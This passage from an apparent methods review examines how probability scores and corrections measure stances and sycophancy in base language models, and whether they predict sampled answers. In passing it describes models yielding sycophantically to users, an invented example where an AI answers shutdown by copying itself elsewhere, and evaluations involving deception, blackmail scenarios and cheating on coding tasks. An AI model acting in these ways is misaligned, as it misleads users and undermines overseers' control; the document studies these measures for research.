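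The low scores have the same weakness as the 45% in Tice and colleagues' study. If the sycophantic answer is A as often as B, a model that chooses by letter, regardless of content, on 80% of questions and agrees with the user on 68.5% of the others also scores 53.7%. This is a realistic concern for davinci, which handled lettered exam questions badly in Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests. The rerun is good evidence that OpenAI's base models did not show the strong sycophancy that Perez and colleagues reported, but weaker evidence that the user's opinion had no effect on them.

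### Subtracting the effect of a mere mention

A user's opinion also adds words to the prompt, and a model may repeat them without deferring to anyone. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five open model families, mostly on exam-style questions with up to four lettered options. Before each question they inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and they varied who made the claim and how reliable that person was.

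They measured how far the sentence moved the model in log-odds:

lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the sentence − lead with the sentence

A constant bias toward a letter appears in both leads and cancels in the push, so this measure needs no correction for it. The answer switches to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1.0 and a push of 1.5, and its tuned version has a lead of 6.0 and a push of 3.0. Only the base model changes its answer, although the tuned model's push is twice as large. In the real models, training after the base stage made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, so counting changed answers can make a tuned model look less sycophantic than it is.

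As a baseline, Yao and colleagues used a sentence that mentions a letter without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B." This had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, a statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as the baseline. A professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about 1 to the log-odds of the named option, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%.

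After accounting for the baseline, base models' apparent deference to a source that is nearly always wrong is mostly an effect of repeating a letter. What remains is a modest preference for better sources, which seems to be real because the tuned models largely share it. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between suggestions, such as a professor's against the unreliable stranger's, in every model family and on four benchmarks. The base model and its released version agreed on which suggestion had more effect in 196 of 200 cases.

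Subtracting the effect of mentioning an option may remove too much. People seldom point out that B is one of the options unless B matters, so a model could reasonably treat the sentence as a hint. The baseline would then include some deference, just as a domain premise can include part of a stance.

### Subtracting a neutral reply

Sycophancy can also mean giving up an answer when the user objects. Huang and Cai (2026) measured this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* across 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They showed each model a short moral account and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", written as if the assistant had given it. After the user's reply, they measured the probabilities of the two verdict words, rescaled them to sum to one, and averaged them over both answer orders. They tested every account with each verdict in turn so that a general bias toward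 the word "wrong" would not be mistaken for giving in to the user.

Their correction subtracts the rate at which the model drops its verdict after a neutral reply, in which the user only mentions having looked at the question again. At the end of the first stage of training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average probability of dropping the verdict was 0.46 after the neutral reply. An opposing opinion added 0.24. Without the neutral reply as a baseline, the model would have appeared to give in to pressure about 70% of the time.

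A model that ignores the verdict in the prompt has a baseline of 0.5. If it says "wrong" with probability p whichever verdict the prompt contains, it drops an "acceptable" verdict with probability p and a "wrong" verdict with probability 1 − p, which average 0.5. At 0.46, OLMo-3 7B was barely holding any position, so the extra 0.24 is better described as following the user's words than as abandoning a view.

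Huang and Cai found that yielding usually appears before any assistant training, but at different points in different models. In OLMo-3 7B, the corrected figure jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction-style text entered the training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout base training, although its data also included some instruction-style text.

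This variation makes the dispute between Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist less puzzling, since two companies' base models could easily differ as much as these do. Yao and colleagues suggest another explanation: base models already defer to claims in the prompt, but models learn to give in to objections mainly in later training. That may explain why other studies disagree, but not this dispute, because nostalgebraist reused Perez and colleagues' questions, in which nobody objects to an earlier answer.

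The two 2026 studies also differ on whether base models change their answers when a user disagrees. Yao and colleagues had models answer factual questions, then had the user reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, especially answers with large leads. Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves and asked about morality, where a base model may have little basis for favoring either side.

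Even a well-corrected average from a base model has limited use for predicting its tuned version. Huang and Cai tested whether a base model and its released version gave in to pressure most on the same questions, after accounting for answers that change without pressure. In the six released models they compared most closely, the base model's pattern removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while a checkpoint from late in the released model's own tuning removed between 73% and 98%.

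## Whether a corrected score predicts what the model says

It is also unclear how well a base model's scores predict what it writes when it continues the same prompt, and whether corrections improve or worsen that prediction.

### Defining what a model would say

Here, "what a model says" means the distribution of its sampled answers to a given prompt, grouped by meaning. To estimate this distribution, a researcher runs the prompt many times, sampling each token from the model's probabilities, and sorts the answers into groups such as "accepts shutdown", "refuses" and "neither". If 620 of 1,000 answers accept shutdown, in whatever wording, the estimated probability that the model says it accepts is 62%.

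The distribution depends on the prompt and the sampling temperature as well as the model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. With two options, that temperature reduces the 10% to about 4%. The examples below assume a temperature of 1.

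Grouping replies by meaning takes judgement. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read models' written replies to multiple-choice questions and note which option each reply chose. Some replies argued for C and then ended with "Answer: A". Others paired a letter with another option's text, such as "C. bank" when "bank" was option B. The first word can also mislead, since an answer that begins with "Yes" may continue "unless it has a good reason to refuse".

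### What each score estimates

| Score | What it estimates | Chance of some output? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | how often the output begins with this exact string | yes |
| Option share | how often it begins with this option, among outputs that begin with a listed option | yes, within that group |
| Order-averaged share | the same, when the options come in random order | roughly |
| Length-normalized score | how predictable the answer's tokens are on average | no |
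| PMI score | how much the question raises the answer's probability | no |
| Contextually calibrated score | how an option's probability compares with its probability after an empty question | no |

Correcting a score does not change how often the model gives an answer. In Example 1, "Yes" has a raw probability of 0.05, so about 50 of 1,000 sampled answers would begin with it, while "No, it should protect itself" would appear about once in 1.2 million samples.

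The option share of 99.998% for "Yes" leaves out the other 950 answers. Low option mass is common in base models. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag of, say, 98 blue and 99 red ones, then added up the probabilities of the two colour words, including variants with a capital letter or a leading space. The total was between 0.30 and 0.54 for the base versions of eight open models, and between 0.54 and 1.00 for the tuned versions.

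Lovering and colleagues find the split between two options unclear when their total probability is around 0.30, and start to interpret it above about 0.75. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, but the reasoning is sound, because when most of the probability is elsewhere, the split describes a small and possibly unusual part of what the model writes.

Base models can reach a high option mass with a suitable prompt. When asked for a number from a stated range, the same eight base models put between 0.82 and 0.96 of their probability on the valid numbers. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, option mass came close to 100% with lettered options and one worked example. When option mass is that high, a letter's share is nearly the probability that the model writes that letter, but it may differ from the probability that a longer answer would express the same view.

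An order-averaged score applies to a group of people who see the two option orders equally often, not to a person who sees one of them. In Example 2, a person who sees "accept" as option A gets "accept" in 70% of the replies that choose a letter, while the average for the group is 55%. That average is exact only if the option mass is the same in both orders. Suppose the mass is 0.9 when "accept" comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The chance of a reply choosing "accept" is then 0.63 in the first order and 0.12 in the second. Across both orders, "accept" makes up (0.63 + 0.12) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 62.5%, of the listed replies.

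Contextual calibration lowers the 70% in Example 2 to 55.7%. The corrected figure is a worse forecast for that prompt than the uncorrected one, because the bias toward the letter A also affects what the model writes. The correction estimates what the model would choose without that bias. This may be the right quantity for a study of attitudes, but nobody can sample from the unbiased model to check it.

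Length-normalized and PMI scores are not probabilities, as Qian and colleagues point out. The PMI score of "Yes" in Example 1 would correspond to a probability of 2.7, which is greater than 1. Rescaling the scores to sum to one hides this problem without fixing it.

### An answer that PMI favours and the model almost never writes

**Example 4 (invented).** A researcher uses the cloze format to ask a base model whether an AI should accept being shut down, and scores three answers.

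| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after the premise | Option share | PMI score | PMI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| No | 0.20 | 0.15 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| It should copy itself elsewhere | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.0002% | 6.9 | 99.7% |

In 1,000 sampled answers, the researcher would expect about 300 that begin with "Yes" and 200 that begin with "No". The chance that the third answer appears even once among them is about one in 1,000. PMI still gives it almost the whole share, because it is 1,000 times as probable after the question as after the premise.

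The PMI share could be 99.7% even if the model almost never recommended escape in any wording. A defender of PMI could reply that the model may express the same idea in other words, which is the problem of surface form competition. This is possible because half of the model's probability is off the list. But all the ways of recommending escape could still add up to only one answer in 10,000, and the PMI share would be the same.

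PMI shares match the sampled distribution of ideas if the wording penalties cancel and the premise makes all the ideas equally likely. Example 4 fails the second condition because, without the question in the prompt, "Yes" is 200 million times as probable as the escape answer.

The high PMI score is still informative, because a researcher may well want to know that the model has learned from its training text to associate shutdown with escape. But it would be wrong to report that the model favours escape, if "favours" means that the model would give that answer.

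### First letters and written answers in tuned models

The most direct tests compare letter probabilities with written answers, mostly in models trained as assistants. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six such models 414 opinion-poll questions on public issues and the MMLU exam questions. They recorded which letter had the highest probability as the first token, then let the model write its most likely answer. For the opinion questions, they trained a classifier to read the written answers, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time. They also shuffled the options into ten orders.

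On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed in as many as 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70B version, and was generally lower in the Mistral models. The next table gives the MMLU results in percent. All the models are tuned versions.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first letter | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
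| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |

Much of the disagreement does not show up in accuracy. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a different answer on about one question in seven, but its two accuracy figures are less than a percentage point apart because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

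Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused to answer up to 51.4% of the opinion questions and every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. A researcher who scored only the answer letters would have recorded a moral judgement for each question in that section. Santurkar and colleagues had reported low refusal rates on opinion polls, so one group of models may not behave like another.

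Wang and colleagues also added a dummy example ending in "Answer: C" to the prompt. Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest letter probability on about 85% of the opinion questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Stance research on base models has the same problem, because worked examples are one of the best ways to raise option mass but can also bias the model toward particular letters.

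Written answers usually changed less than letters when the options were reordered. With the loosest instruction, Llama 2 7B's entropy over the ten orders was 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for letters, where zero means the same answer every time. Some of this stability probably comes from refusals, which don't depend on the order of the options. Mixtral generally refused less than the Llama models, and its written answers were less stable than its letters (0.68 compared with 0.52).

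How closely letters match written answers depends heavily on how much freedom the prompt allows. Molfese and colleagues compared three ways of finding a model's answer with human readings of 1,000 written replies from eight tuned models. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. The extraction model is a language model that other researchers trained to find the chosen option in a reply.

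| Prompt | Letter probabilities | Text patterns | Extraction model | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format required | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning before the answer | – | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Letter probabilities are a fairly good substitute for the model's written answer when the prompt requires a fixed answer format, but a much worse one when the model can answer freely. The second row has no entry for them because the model writes its reasoning before it reaches a letter. Many current assistant models reason first in this way, so a first-letter score measures a reply they would not give.

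The two methods again agree more closely on average accuracy than on individual answers. When no answer format was required, mean accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU was 58.3% by letter probability and 59.7% by the extraction model, although the kappa for individual answers was 74.7.

### Base models and raw scores

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, found that in most cases base models' generated answers matched their option-letter scores less often than those of assistant-trained models did, even though refusals and polite openings such as "Sure" come largely from assistant training. They used prompts that listed the options and compared the generated answers with two raw scores, one for the option letters and one for the full option sequences. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score gave the same option as the generated answer. TruthfulQA is a set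 of questions that invite common false beliefs.

| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, full options | TruthfulQA, letters | TruthfulQA, full options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B, base | 25.2 | 23.9 | 42.2 | 21.2 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 43.5 | 64.9 | 38.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 69.3 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 82.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 76.4 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 26.4 |
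| Llama 2 70B, chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 59.5 |

Two unrelated methods that spread their choices evenly over four options would agree 25% of the time. On MMLU, LLaMA-1 7B's generated answers agreed with the choices from either score no more often than that. The generated answers were right on 37.1% of the questions, but the letter choices were right on 24.8%, about chance. The model could write down some knowledge that its letter probabilities did not reflect.

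Neither score is reliably closer to the written answers. Scores for full options matched them better for Mistral 7B on MMLU, while scores for letters matched them far better for Llama 2 7B. The prompts may account for some of the disagreement, since the letter prompt ended with "The correct answer is" and the full-option prompt added the word "option". Lyu and colleagues compared only the top choices. Their results therefore show that raw scores often fail to predict what a base model writes, but they don't show whether a correction would help.

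### Corrected scores and sampled text

Few tests compare corrected scores with continuations sampled from base models. The original studies of PMI and contextual calibration measured accuracy, not whether the corrected scores predict what the model writes. The closest evidence concerns length normalization.

Shen and colleagues measured models' values with 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used the option letters, the full answers (such as "A. Strongly agree") and ten replies sampled at a temperature of 1. Most of the models were tuned, but some were base versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen. For the full answers, they rescaled the inverse perplexity. This is per-token length normalization, because inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

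Of the three methods, length normalization produced the scores that changed least when the researchers reworded the prompt or reversed or replaced the labels. That may be partly because dividing by length shrinks preferences. Suppose a model gives the letter A 90% and B 10%, and each answer has three more tokens that the model copies from the prompt with near certainty. Averaging the log-probabilities over all four tokens lowers A's share from 90% to 63%, and it also divides any change in the letter's log-odds by four. Shen and colleagues note that a method giving every option an equal share would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

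Most of the base models changed their top answer more often than their tuned versions did, although the base models' distributions shifted less. The base models' options were close in probability, so a small change was enough to put a different one first. This is another reason to report shares for base models, not only the winning option.

The sampled replies are also an imperfect standard. When a reply contained no valid option, Shen and colleagues divided it equally among all the options. For a base model that often gives off-topic replies, this rule would produce a nearly even distribution, which a reader could mistake for balanced opinions. Counting such replies separately would avoid the problem.

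The study then tested whether the measured values predicted judgements about actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday situations for each survey question. In one, a character's spouse suggests that the spouse's elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a care facility. The models rated each action separately. The correlation between a value's probability and the rating of the matching action was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Using sampled replies instead raised the correlation to about 0.4 for two Qwen models, but did not consistently improve it. Smaller models often had no significant correlation or a negative one. The models only rated actions and did not perform them, so the link to behaviour may be weaker than these figures suggest.

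Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, come closer to the missing comparison. They studied whether six open models, probably base versions judging by their names, use the right pronouns for a person. For the probability test, they filled a gap in a sentence with each pronoun (he, she, they or the newer pronoun xe) and chose the version with the lowest perplexity, which is again a length-normalized score. For the writing test, they sampled five continuations of 50 tokens each and looked at the first pronoun.

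The two tests disagreed on 20.2% of cases overall and on 24.2% of those with xe. The correlation between them was close to zero, from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, in a dataset whose creators wrote the sentences themselves. It rose to between 0.40 and 0.76 in a dataset where Subramonian and colleagues made the test sentences from the models' own continuations.

Scores on sentences that a model would never write are thus poor predictors of what it does write. Answer lists for stance questions have the same weakness, since researchers usually write them without looking at the model's output. A simple remedy is to sample a few hundred answers from the model first and build the list from the common ones. Those options would also tend to have higher option mass.

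Part of the disagreement arose because the writing test counted a continuation with no pronoun as correct. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the models often repeated the person's name or job instead of using a pronoun. Scoring only four pronouns misses this strategy, as scoring only "Yes" and "No" would miss a reply that changed the subject.

Researchers still treat length-normalized scores as choices. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores six possible replies to each situation, takes the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, and generates no text. Its main measure is the change in how often a model chooses a reply after training. Comparing the model before and after training removes some of the advantage a reply gets from its length or wording, but this still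 measures a change in scores, and the replies people would see might change more or less than the scores do.

A researcher could test this directly for base models by sampling answers to each stance question, grouping them by meaning, and checking which score comes closest to the resulting percentages. This would not be difficult, but it would require many samples. With 1,000 answers and an even split, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If only 5% of the answers express a listed view, as the option mass in Example 1 might suggest, about 50 remain, and the standard error of their split rises to 7 points.

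### The case for trusting probabilities over prompted answers

Written answers may also be the wrong standard for judging a corrected score. Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that probabilities can reveal knowledge that a model fails to show when asked a question.

"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" compares two ways of testing a model's knowledge of English. The direct method checks whether the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The prompting method asks whether a sentence is good English and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or shows both sentences and asks which is better. The paper tests both methods on four kinds of task, using three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.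 The direct method nearly always did as well as prompting or better. The further a task and its prompt were from plain word prediction, the less the two methods agreed.

Hu and Levy connect this to the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model might have learned a rule of grammar but be unable to apply it to a question about grammar, so a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that the knowledge is missing. By the same argument, the near-even answers of base models to census questions do not prove that the models have no leanings.

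Hu and Levy's argument supports corrected answer scores less than it may seem to. They used probabilities on both sides of their comparison and did not sample any text. They contrast predicting language with answering questions about it, and a lettered question about shutdown belongs with the second. Their sentence pairs also differ by only a word or so, which leaves little difference in length or wording to correct. Their argument best fits the design modelled on WinoGrande, which scores the same words after two different openings.

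Hu and Levy could tell that measuring probabilities directly was usually better than asking the model, because grammar also has right answers. A question about shutdown has no agreed right answer, so the choice of method depends on the purpose. The model's replies are the better evidence for predicting what it will say. The probabilities of answers that a base model rarely writes may help a researcher study what later training might draw out of it, but the researcher would still need to show that they predict the later model's behavior.

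Later work has not confirmed a general advantage for direct probabilities. Hu and Levy themselves found an exception in a small Mandarin Chinese test, where the direct method chose the better sentence 60% of the time and the prompts about 80%. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests what models infer from a speaker's choice of words, found that the two methods often gave different results, but neither was consistently more accurate. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared free answers, several probability scores, ratings and a measure of text similarity on a related task. The models' answers depended on the method, both within a single model and across models.

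### From multiple-choice questions to realistic tasks

Even a written answer to a multiple-choice question may not predict what a model does elsewhere. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a research post from March 2026, tested this with synthetic documents and questions released by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI made three copies of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

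On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour most aligned and the one trained on bad behaviour least. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the questions drawn from a textbook, which are slightly less closely related to the documents.

In realistic conversations, the order of the three copies mostly disappeared. The researchers ran seven tests, including ones for deception and for following OpenAI's published rules of behaviour. The copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on five. The copy trained on good behaviour did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third copy on every test, and the researchers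 suggest that training on any documents about alignment may matter more than how the AI systems in them behave.

In the last group of tests, the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly on these tasks.

These models reasoned before answering, so the experiment does not test letter probabilities or any correction to them. It tests whether a disposition shown in multiple-choice answers predicts conduct, and the multiple-choice results predicted it poorly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they used one model and one set of documents. The conversations and tasks differed from the training documents in both format and content, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The smaller gap on the textbook questions, which kept the multiple-choice format, suggests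 that unfamiliar content was at least part of the reason for the poor prediction. Giving the same models the original scenarios as open-ended tasks would show how much the format contributed.
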